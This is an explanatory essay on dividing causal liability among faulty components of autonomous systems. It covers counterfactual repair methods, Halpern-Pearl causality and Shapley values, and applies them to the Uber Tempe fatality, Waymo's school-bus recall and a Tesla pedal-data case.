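To find a component's share, Aryan and colleagues take each causal group that contains it, repair the other members and measure how deep the failure still is. They average these depths over the groups, then scale the results so that the shares add up to 1. In the three-part brake, the speedometer is a causal group on its own, so there is nothing else to repair and its score is the full depth of 170. The radar has the same score, so the speedometer and radar suppliers each pay half.

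In a harder example, the brake has a speedometer, a radar, a braking coefficient and a final stage that sets the force. The final stage multiplies each pair of the first three values, picks the largest product and adds a constant. The speedometer and radar are again 10 too high, the coefficient is 8 too high and the final stage adds 10 too much. The force is again 420. Repairing either the speedometer or the radar alone lowers it only to 380, because the product of the other two values is still large. Repairing the coefficient alone changes nothing. Repairing any two of the three brings the force below 250.

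Repairing the radar leaves the failure 130 deep, and repairing the coefficient leaves it 170 deep, so the speedometer's score is the average, 150. The radar also scores 150. The coefficient scores 130, because repairing either the speedometer or the radar leaves the failure 130 deep. The suppliers of the speedometer, radar and coefficient therefore pay about 35%, 35% and 30%, and the supplier of the final stage pays nothing. It seems reasonable that the coefficient's supplier pays slightly less, since its error is slightly smaller.

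Under this measure, a supplier never pays for a component that met its specification. The outside values include external conditions, such as extreme weather. If those conditions alone would have been enough to cause the failure, no component is a cause and no supplier pays.

### How the definition of failure changes the verdict

A simpler brake, in which the danger is braking too weakly, shows how much the division of liability depends on the failure set. Its braking force is 100 with no fault, 60 if only the speedometer is faulty, 50 if only the radar is faulty and 30 if both are. Both were faulty in the accident.

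| Failure means a force below | Repairs that avert it | Speedometer's share | Radar's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Only both together | 40% | 60% |
| 55 | The radar alone | 0% | 100% |
| 40 | Either one | 50% | 50% |

With a limit of 80, repairing only the radar leaves the force 20 short of the limit, so the speedometer's score is 20. Repairing only the speedometer leaves it 30 short, so the radar's score is 30. With a limit of 55, repairing only the radar is enough but repairing only the speedometer is not, so the radar's supplier pays everything. The sensors and the crash are the same in all three rows.

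The speedometer's supplier would therefore prefer a contract limit of 55, and the radar's supplier would prefer 40. A limit chosen after the accident would decide how liability is divided, so it would be better to take the limit from the assurance case, where engineers should already have worked out how much force the car needs to stop in time.

A small change in the force limit can make another supplier liable. Aryan and colleagues extend their method to specifications with tolerances, where repairing a part means moving its output to the nearest permitted value. In their example, the force is 326 and the limit is again 250. Only repairing the speedometer and the radar together averts the failure, so their suppliers pay about 80% and 20%. Repairing the speedometer and the control unit would have left a force of 253. If the limit had been 255, that pair would also have been a cause. The control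 unit's supplier would then have paid about 11% instead of nothing, and the radar supplier's share would have fallen to about 11%.

Depth is also harder to interpret when the failure condition combines several quantities. If failure means that the obstacle is too close and the force too low, the distance to the edge of the failure set may depend on whether engineers measure the gap in metres or centimetres. Aryan and colleagues recommend basing the condition on a single outcome, such as impact speed, where possible.

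### Redundant and pre-empted causes

With a limit of 80, either fault alone would have made the brake fail. Neither fault therefore counts as a cause under the ordinary but-for test, as with the missed pedestrian and the jammed actuator. Aryan and colleagues avoid this result by testing groups. In an older definition, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead consider whether the outcome would depend on an event if certain other facts were different.

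Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of an election won 11–0. No single vote made a difference. But if five voters had chosen the other candidate, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. Every vote for the winner is therefore a cause of the victory.

Pre-emption is harder. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw fails the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl's definition correctly identifies Suzy's throw as the sole cause, but only if the model includes which rock hit the bottle. If the model includes just the two throws and the broken bottle, the definition counts both throws as causes.

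In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern simplified the test by allowing other facts to be held fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so if we keep that fact and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. In the election, any group of six votes is now a cause, and a single vote is only part of one. Halpern proved that this version is stricter than the earlier ones, but knew of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one.

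Pre-emption could easily happen in a car whose control unit switches the brake off as soon as either sensor sends an impossible reading. If both sensors were broken and the speedometer sent such a reading a tenth of a second before the radar did, repairing only one of them would not have kept the brake on. The but-for definition in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* treats the two sensors together as the cause, so each supplier pays half, whereas Halpern and Pearl's definition treats the speedometer alone as the cause. The radar's supplier could reasonably object to paying half for a shutdown that its part did not trigger. Aryan and colleagues note that their framework can use other definitions of cause, and that they chose the but-for test because it is quick to compute.

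### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley values

Chockler and Halpern also measure how responsible each cause is. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the cause. Each voter for the winner has a degree of 1/6 after an 11–0 victory and 1 after a 6–5 victory. The degrees need not add up to 1, so they can't be used directly as shares of a bill, and they don't depend on how large each error was.

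Chockler and Halpern's separate measure of blame takes into account what someone knew or should have known. Suppose only one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and none of them knows who it is. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The difference could matter for a radar supplier if the carmaker never told it how accurate the radar had to be.

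Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Each player's share is the average amount they add, taken over every order in which the players could join. For the brake, the players are the components, and joining means being repaired. Legal scholars and economists have proposed dividing joint liability this way, but someone still has to decide what a repair is worth. It could be worth the reduction in the failure's depth, or it could count only if it averts the failure. The choice matters in the simple brake, where each cell gives the speedometer first and then the radar:

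| Failure means a force below | Aryan and colleagues | Shapley, by depth | Shapley, averted or not | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40%, 60% | 40%, 60% | 50%, 50% | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 55 | 0%, 100% | 40%, 60% | 0%, 100% | 0, 1 |
| 40 | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 1, 1 |

The disagreement in the middle row is about whether a supplier should pay for making a failure worse. The limit is 55, so a force of 30 falls 25 short. Repairing the speedometer removes 20 of that shortfall if it is done before repairing the radar and nothing if it is done after, for an average of 10. The radar's average is 15. If 20 more units of force would have turned a death into a broken leg, there is a strong case for charging the speedometer's supplier, even though the brake would still have failed with only the speedometer repaired.

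The methods also differ in how many groups of repairs they must evaluate. Shapley values require the result of every possible group, which means 16,384 groups for 14 components and more than a billion for 30. Aryan and colleagues instead limit each group to at most three components, which leaves 469 groups for 14 components and 4,525 for 30. They justify the limit with evidence from software testing that interactions among more than three parts are rare. But if a failure could be averted only by repairing four components at once, their method would find no cause.

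Halpern and Pearl's definition is even harder to compute. Depending on the version, checking whether something is a cause belongs to the complexity class D₁ᴾ or D₂ᴾ, and no known method solves the hardest problems in either class in polynomial time. This hardly matters for a brake with three parts, so a carmaker could use whichever definition seemed fairest.

### Tests on random systems

Aryan and colleagues compared their shares with Shapley values on randomly generated systems of 5 to 14 components. A solver found situations in which each system failed as delivered but would not have failed as specified. They ran 1,000 cases for each number of components and each limit on group size (one, two or three).

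The two methods gave identical shares in at least three-quarters of the cases. A disagreement counted as large if the differences between the shares added up to more than 0.4, which is the same as moving over a fifth of the bill from some suppliers to others. With groups of up to three components, large disagreements occurred in 7.3% of cases or fewer at every system size. With groups of up to two, they occurred in 18.3% of the systems with ten components. Raising the limit on group size didn't always bring the results closer to the Shapley values. For systems with 14 components, the rate of large disagreements was 4.0% when only single components were allowed and 7.1% with groups of up to three.

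These percentages are the proportions of cases with a large disagreement between the methods. The paper mislabels them as p-values and concludes that the methods do not differ significantly, but the disagreement would matter to a supplier in one of those cases. The random systems also used linear equations, whereas the example brake multiplies its readings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method that needs less computation often matches Shapley values in linear systems, but weaker evidence about real brakes.

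The search is smaller when components do not interact, meaning they never belong to the same causal group. Aryan and colleagues prove that this holds when a failure requires several conditions at once and each condition concerns separate variables. Their example is a car with a three-part emergency brake and a three-part lane-changing system, which crashes only if both systems fail. Repairing either system would prevent the crash, so no causal group needs parts from both, and there are 14 groups to check instead of 63. The proof would not apply if either system's failure were enough to cause a crash, because preventing it might then require repairs to both.

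### Blame from a single recorded run

Replacing one part and recalculating requires knowing how the other parts would respond to new inputs. Aryan and colleagues can do this without the suppliers' code, but they must be able to run the components. After an accident, an investigator may have only the log of a single run. Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014) point out in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* that Halpern and Pearl's definition is of little help in that case, because it requires the structural equations.

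*Causality Analysis in Contract Violation* (Gössler, Le Métayer and Raclet, 2010) presents an earlier method for such logs. A contract here is a component's specification. The method replaces a component's faulty log entries with correct ones and checks whether the failure disappears. It leaves the recorded behaviour of components that met their contracts unchanged.

*Contract-based Blame Assignment by Trace Analysis* (Wang, Ayoub and colleagues, 2013) gives a case where this goes wrong. A coordinator in an operating theatre sends one message towards a laser scalpel and another towards a ventilator. Each message passes through two components in turn, and the first garbles it. The safety requirement concerns only the laser, so the ventilator's components cannot be to blame.

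Correcting the garbled ventilator message changes the next component's input. The 2010 method keeps that input as recorded, so it cannot construct any run in which the first ventilator component behaves correctly. The method counts a component as a cause if the failure disappears in every run in which that component behaves correctly. Since the first ventilator component has no such runs, it meets this condition automatically and is counted as a cause, even though it had nothing to do with the failure.

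Wang and colleagues instead let a correction spread to later components, which respond according to their contracts. Only the laser component is then to blame. Any faulty component that is not under test keeps its recorded output, because nobody knows what it would have done otherwise. This assumption can change the verdict. In the three-part brake from *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, the faulty control unit would keep applying a force of 420 even with both sensors repaired. The failure would disappear only with repairs to both the control unit and one of the sensors. The control unit would then be part of every cause, whereas running the actual components clears it completely.

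The abstract of *A Hybrid Approach to Causality Analysis* (2015) reports better precision when investigators can emulate components instead of relying on their contracts. Gössler and Aştefănoaei improved the log-based method by working out which later entries a fault could have affected and reconstructing only those. They also included timing, which Wang and colleagues had left out, and which would be needed to analyse a brake that acts correctly but half a second late. They tried the method on models of a pacemaker and a chemical reactor. A carmaker could require a working copy of each component and a tamper-evident log in its supply contracts, so that the parties would not have to argue about either after a crash.

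### When the specification is missing or is only a rate

To use any of these methods, an investigator must know what a correct component would have done. That is easy for a speedometer, but SMIRK's perception model can miss 7% of nearby pedestrians and still meet its specification, so a correct model could also miss a given pedestrian. If the investigator compares the model with a perfect detector, the supplier pays for every miss, including those the carmaker agreed to accept. The supplier pays nothing if the correct model is allowed to miss the same pedestrian, even when the supplied model misses far more than 7% overall.

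Tolerances solve part of the problem. If the model places a pedestrian 90 centimetres from their true position and the limit is 50, the repaired output is the nearest permitted value, 50 centimetres off. A missed pedestrian has no nearest permitted value, because the 7% allowance applies to many pedestrians together. A contract could charge the supplier for misses above the allowance. If the model misses 10% of pedestrians in similar conditions, 3 in every 10 misses are excess, so the supplier might pay 30% of its share for each miss. The companies would have to agree in advance on what counts as similar conditions.

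Sometimes there is no specification, as with the picture of a person on the side of a bus. The calculation then cannot begin, because there is no agreed correct output to substitute for the actual one. A wrong specification can be worse, because the calculation still gives an answer. In one example, Wang and colleagues find that the coordinator and the laser component were each a cause of a dangerous state. They then suppose that someone had mistakenly written the coordinator's bad output into its contract. The coordinator no longer counts as faulty, and the method attributes the dangerous state to the laser component alone.

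Wang and colleagues therefore require that the system cannot fail if every component meets its contract. A car with a learned perception model does not meet this requirement, since it can hit a pedestrian even when every claim in its assurance case holds. The carmaker that set the 7% limit then seems the natural party to pay, but Aryan and colleagues leave manufacturers' design flaws to future work. Product liability law may still give the victim a legal claim, regardless of the contract between the companies.

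### Parts that have adapted to each other's errors

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi et al., 2017) found that improving one component can also make a system worse if other parts had adapted to that component's errors. Engineers call such parts entangled. This is a particular risk with learned components, because a model trained on another part's output can learn to compensate for that part's mistakes.

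A hypothetical brake should apply a force of 100 and fails below 80. The radar's error lowers the force by 30. Engineers tuned the control unit with this radar, so to compensate, the unit adds 30 more than its specification allows, and the car has braked correctly for years. Then the speedometer develops a fault that lowers the force by 25, to 75, and the car hits someone.

| Repair | Force | Failure averted? |
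|---|---|---|
| Speedometer | 100 | Yes |
| Radar | 105 | Yes |
| Control unit | 45 | No |
| Radar and control unit | 75 | No |

The speedometer and the radar are each a but-for cause, so under the formula in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* each supplier pays half. The radar's supplier could reply that the radar's error was harmless until the speedometer broke. If the radar had been accurate from the start, the engineers would have tuned the control unit differently, and the force in the accident would still have been 75. Replacing the radar only at the moment of the accident creates a brake that nobody would have built, with an accurate radar and a control unit that corrects for an inaccurate one.

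The companies could agree to treat the radar and the control unit as one component, since repairing both would not have averted the failure. The speedometer's supplier would then pay everything. But the carmaker would have to know that the control unit had adapted to the radar. If the control unit is learned, that adaptation might be spread over millions of numbers that nobody set by hand. One way to find it is to retrain the control unit with an accurate radar and replay the accident with the retrained version.

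## Three road investigations involving Uber, Waymo and Tesla

An investigator who has equations for every component can repair one part at a time and recalculate the outcome. Investigators of real crashes seldom have such equations, but those who studied a death in Tempe, Arizona, came fairly close. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. An experimental self-driving system installed by Uber was driving the car. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from sensor logs, phone records and video of the road and the operator.

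### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. When they detected an object, the software classified it as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and used the class to predict its path. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Its predictions also used the object's earlier positions, but it discarded them whenever the class changed.

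| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
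| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Too late to steer around it; software suspends braking for one second |
| About 1 | | | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

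Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. Two of her positions would have been enough to show that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane, but each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and did not use her earlier positions. It never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it might have predicted her path from her movement, but its designers had made no other provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

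The one-second delay in braking was deliberate. Uber's engineers had limited the software to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and the deceleration could grow by only 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software held off braking for one second so that it could check whether the danger was real and the operator could take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. If the car could avoid the collision within the limits after the delay, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake hard for no reason.

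The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said this was because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the car's brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone, which lay near the bottom of the centre console. She had looked down in that direction for 34% of the time the car was moving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

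### Checking each candidate

An investigator can ask of each component whether it broke a specification and whether changing its behaviour would have saved Herzberg's life:

| Candidate | Did it break a specification? | Would changing it have averted the death? |
|---|---|---|
| Object classification | Unclear | Probably, if it had recognised a pedestrian early and consistently |
| Loss of tracking history | No, it was part of the design | Probably |
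| Delayed braking | No, it was part of the design | Only together with other changes to the braking rules |
| Volvo's emergency brake | No, it was off by design | Probably |
| Operator | Yes, Uber required her to watch the road and banned phone use | Probably |

The NTSB cites no accuracy requirement that would make the software's classification errors a fault. It describes the system as developmental, with errors to be expected. No sensor reported a failure during the trip.

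The best evidence on classification and tracking is a counterfactual replay, a re-run of the crash with some components changed. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's tracking history when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. This version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking about half a second later and avoided the crash. Uber had also changed the emergency braking rules by then, but this probably didn't affect the result, because stopping from that distance required a deceleration of less than 3 metres per second squared, well within the old limits. The replay therefore supports repairing perception and prediction, but it can't separate the effect of better classification from the effect of keeping the history. It also came from the company whose software was under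 investigation.

The one-second pause is an easy suspect, since the software knew that a collision was imminent and did not brake. But removing the pause alone would have changed little, because the rule against braking hard just to soften an impact would still have applied. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from Herzberg at that point, travelling at 43 mph. A rough calculation shows what different repairs might have done:

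| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| As happened | 39 mph |
| No pause, hard braking allowed, old limits | 30 to 35 mph |
| The same, with braking that builds up four times as fast | Just over 20 mph |
| Immediate braking at the most the road surface allowed | The car just stops in time |

Uber adopted the faster build-up after the crash. Herzberg would have had a much better chance of surviving a collision at 20 mph than at 39. The pause was therefore a cause only in combination with the other braking rules, just as the failure in the emergency brake could be averted only by repairing two parts together.

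Volvo tested its own brake by simulating the collision with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The brake would have avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to get past, and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation is strong evidence, but it assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian detection was meant to prevent or soften a collision. A track test by the British firm Thatcham Research, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, also found that the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

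The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. This estimate is cautious, because two seconds before impact the car was still nearly 40 metres away and could have stopped from 44 mph in about 21 metres with maximum braking.

The car's camera recorded the road as darker than it was. Herzberg appears in the video only about two seconds before the impact, which would have made Vasquez seem much less responsible and her employer much more so. When police drove the same car towards the scene at 5 mph, under the same lighting, the driver could see an officer in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away. An investigator who relied on the video would have underestimated how much time a driver had to react.

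Vasquez best fits the definition of a culpable component because she is the only one in the table with both a clear breach and a probable effect on the outcome. But this is partly because Uber had given her clear rules. It had apparently set no comparable requirement for the software to recognise someone crossing the road, even though its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators had reported meeting jaywalkers. If investigators look only for broken specifications, a company can make its staff look responsible by giving them stricter rules than its software.

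### Probable cause and criminal liability

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

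The but-for test does not explain why the NTSB called the operator's inattention the probable cause and Uber's decisions only contributing factors, because several of those decisions also seem to have been necessary for the death. The ranking is also not a finding of liability. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages.

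Prosecutors reached different decisions about the company and the operator. The case went to Yavapai County because the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber before. In a letter to that office, Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk (2019), found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable but gave no reasons. She also doubted that the collision video showed events accurately and recommended that an expert analyze what the operator would or should have seen.

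Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) placed her on supervised probation for three years from 28 July 2023. The prosecutor argued that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer told the court that the state government, Uber and Herzberg were also responsible, 12News reported.

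Because of the plea, no trial court had to compare Vasquez's breach with Uber's design decisions. The outcome has therefore become part of a wider debate about operators taking the blame for automation, but it is weak evidence about which component contributed most to Herzberg's death.

### The systems view of accidents

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that an accident can happen even when no part is broken. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which people, machines and organisations have to keep a system within safe limits. An accident can result when they interact badly or when management controls are too weak. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2026) applies related ideas to the Tempe crash. It reports Leveson's view that investigators should shift their focus from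 causes, which encourage blame, to why events and errors occurred.

Appicharla also draws on the psychologist James Reason, who distinguished active failures from latent ones. An active failure, such as an operator not watching the road, has an immediate effect. A latent failure is a weakness that designers or managers created earlier and that may do no harm for years. Another influence is Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who argued that organisations tend to drift towards unsafe practices under economic pressure. The relaxed safety barrier in Denney and Pai's taxiing aircraft was an example of this drift.

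An analyst applying the systems view to Tempe could start with a condition that must always hold, such as "the car can stop before it reaches a person in the road". They would then list everyone and everything meant to maintain that condition, from the software and the operator to Uber's managers and the state, and ask what each could do, what information it had and why it failed.

The answers in the NTSB investigation fit together badly for Uber:

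- The software suspended braking in an emergency because the operator was supposed to take over.
- Uber accepted the loss of the Volvo brake, although its own system could not do everything that brake could.
- In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, because a new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events.
- Supervisors could check operators on video but rarely did, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.
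- Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

An engineer might have defended any one of these decisions. The pause, for instance, reduced false alarms and might have been reasonable with a second operator in the car. Together, the decisions made one person's attention the main protection against a collision when the software misjudged someone's path. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB cites research that found people are worse at noticing failures in a system that rarely fails, so improving the software could have made her less likely to notice its next mistake.

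Vasquez broke Uber's rules, so the Tempe crash is not a pure example of an accident without a broken part. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed otherwise. If her account had been true, she could have been doing part of her job when the car hit Herzberg. An investigator looking for a broken part might then have found none, even though every weakness in the list would have remained.

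Engineers can reply that they still need to know what to repair, and a finding of inadequate safety culture does not identify a component they can fix. The replay with Uber's revised software was useful because it pointed to particular changes in how the software tracked objects and predicted their paths. The systems view may also explain too much, since after almost any accident someone can find a manager who might have supervised more closely or a regulator who might have asked for more evidence. Such a finding is of little use unless the investigator can say what the manager or regulator should have done and what difference it would have made. Appicharla reports that some researchers object to giving higher-level factors too much attention and recommend balancing management failures against front-line errors.

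The reply is right that specific repairs are needed, but they need not all be to the car. Uber later kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on, put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded an alert when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also set up a separate safety department. If Uber had corrected only the tracking software, another unusual object could have caused a similar crash, because the other safeguards would still have been weak.

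Investigators can also treat supervision as a task with a specification. Suppose Uber had required a supervisor to watch an hour of each operator's video every week. An investigator could check whether the supervisor had done this and whether the video showed Vasquez using her phone, then judge whether Uber would have retrained or dismissed her before the crash. The answers might still be uncertain, but these questions are much more precise than whether Uber had a good safety culture.

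### Waymo's diagnosis of the school-bus problem

After investigators attribute a series of failures to a component, such as a piece of software, they can test their conclusion by repairing the component and seeing whether the failures stop. This test can be difficult, as incidents involving Waymo's driverless robotaxis show. The cars passed stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out, a signal that other traffic must stop because children may be crossing.

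The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an evaluation of Waymo's cars in October 2025 after one in Georgia drove around a stopped bus near students who were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December, the software had long included a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo says that with the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the road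 while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

This is close to Leveson's idea of an accident caused by interaction. The older feature was useful when the predictions were right, and the new predictions might have caused no trouble without it. Waymo repaired the rule that connected them so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of another vehicle's way.

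Waymo reports the following sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| 22 September | First known incident: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in incidents and identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release a correction ahead of schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
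| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo owned the cars and had already updated them, so the recall required no garage visits. The company knew of 12 police citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

The first known incident came soon after the new release reached most of the fleet. That timing supports the diagnosis, but it would also fit any other change in the same release. Engineers could get better evidence by replaying the recorded incidents with only the prediction method restored to its earlier version, then with only the priority rule changed. Waymo says it validated the correction successfully, but gives no results from such tests.

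Even a complete end to the incidents would not have proved every part of the diagnosis. The November release also contained other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, any of which might have stopped the incidents. The new priority rule could also have prevented a car from driving on even if the faulty predictions continued. Which change worked matters to an engineer who wants to know whether the same predictions might cause trouble around ambulances.

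### When the incidents continue after a repair

Austin's school district soon questioned the repair in a letter that The Robot Report describes. The district counted 19 incidents since the start of the school year, including one in which a student was still in the road. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Some of these five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, which weakens them as evidence against the repair. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) places them in November, and the update did not reach every car until November 17. An investigator would need each car's software version to know whether it had the correction.

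A late update cannot explain an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary report from March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus, then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

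The car had stopped and seems to have been waiting for a reply, so the agent's wrong answer was probably a but-for cause. Correcting the rule about obstructing other vehicles would not have corrected the agent's answer. Before naming the agent as the faulty component, however, an investigator would need to know what images the agent saw, how clear they were, how long the agent had to answer, and whether the software had detected the stop arms itself. If the software had detected them, a rule that kept the car stationary until they retracted would have made the agent's mistake harmless. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it released this account.

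In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported completing the repair in November 2025. It will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

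Recurrence has at least three possible explanations, and the cars' logs could help to separate them:

| Explanation | What logs of the earlier incidents would show | What logs of the later incidents would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The cars drove on for some other reason | The same other reason |
| Incomplete repair | The software wrongly treated the car as an obstruction | The same error, despite the update |
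| Second cause | The software wrongly treated the car as an obstruction | A different reason, such as a wrong answer from remote staff |

The January incident seems to point to a second cause, but it is only weak evidence about the other incidents, and more than one explanation may be true. A repair can even expose a second cause. If cars that used to drive on by themselves now wait and ask for help more often, remote staff have more chances to give a wrong answer. No published evidence shows that this happened at Waymo, but the company could check by comparing how many questions its cars asked per school bus encountered before and after the update.

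The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. About nine weeks passed between the wide deployment of the faulty release and the completed update, but almost a year passed between the update and the query. If there were 10 incidents in the first nine weeks and 15 in the next 50 (invented figures), 60% would have come after the repair, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.3. To measure the effect properly, NHTSA would need to know how many times the cars met a stopped school bus in each period. It would also have to allow for changes in reporting, since schools may look more carefully for Waymo cars after news coverage.

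As evidence of improvement, Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But not every incident leads to a citation, and the first known incident in Waymo's own recall report did not. Schools are also closed for much of the summer.

A period without incidents also has to be long enough. If cars with the old software passed one stopped bus in every 1,000, a fleet with new software no better than the old would still have about a 5% chance of meeting 3,000 buses without an incident. With only 500 buses, the chance would be about 61%. Waymo and NHTSA could agree in advance on how many encounters they need and what rate would count as success, so that neither can later choose the period that suits it.

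### What an accelerator record can settle

Investigators have to use Waymo's logs to find out why software set a car moving. In a 2026 crash in Texas involving a Tesla, however, recorded data showed that the driver was pressing the accelerator. If the recording is accurate, at least some of the demand for speed came from the driver, and investigators would have much less reason to suspect that a driver-assistance program had accelerated the car by itself.

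According to the record, the Texas driver was giving the car a command. By contrast, the NTSB found that the probable causes of two earlier Tesla crashes, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018, included inattention and overreliance on automation.

But a pedal reading does not show why a driver pressed the pedal. Drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake. They may also lose consciousness, or press it deliberately because they think the road is clear. If the driver was trying to brake in response to a sudden manoeuvre by the car, the automation could still be a but-for cause of the crash. Investigators would need to know which assistance features were on, what they were doing in the preceding seconds and what warnings the driver received.

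The conclusion an accelerator reading supports about the cause also depends on when the driver first pressed the pedal. If an obstacle was already too close for the car to stop, braking instead would only have made the impact slower. If the driver pressed the pedal much earlier, releasing it and braking could have prevented the collision.

In many cars, pressing the accelerator firmly overrides automatic emergency braking, so the driver keeps control if the system brakes for something harmless. A brake that stays off for this reason meets its specification, as the disabled Volvo brake did in Tempe. An investigator could still simulate the crash without the override. If the car would have stopped, the driver's action and the designers' choice of override would both be but-for causes, but the driver's action might be the only breach.

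Finally, the recorded data has to be accurate. A faulty pedal sensor could report pressure that the driver never applied, and the car would respond to the false signal and log it. Investigators can look for signs of this by examining the pedal and comparing the two position sensors that accelerator pedals commonly have. A second recorder also helps, provided it does not copy the same signal. In Tempe, the NTSB compared Uber's data on the car's movement with data from Volvo's control modules and found that they agreed.

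## Finding the responsible agent in a team of language models

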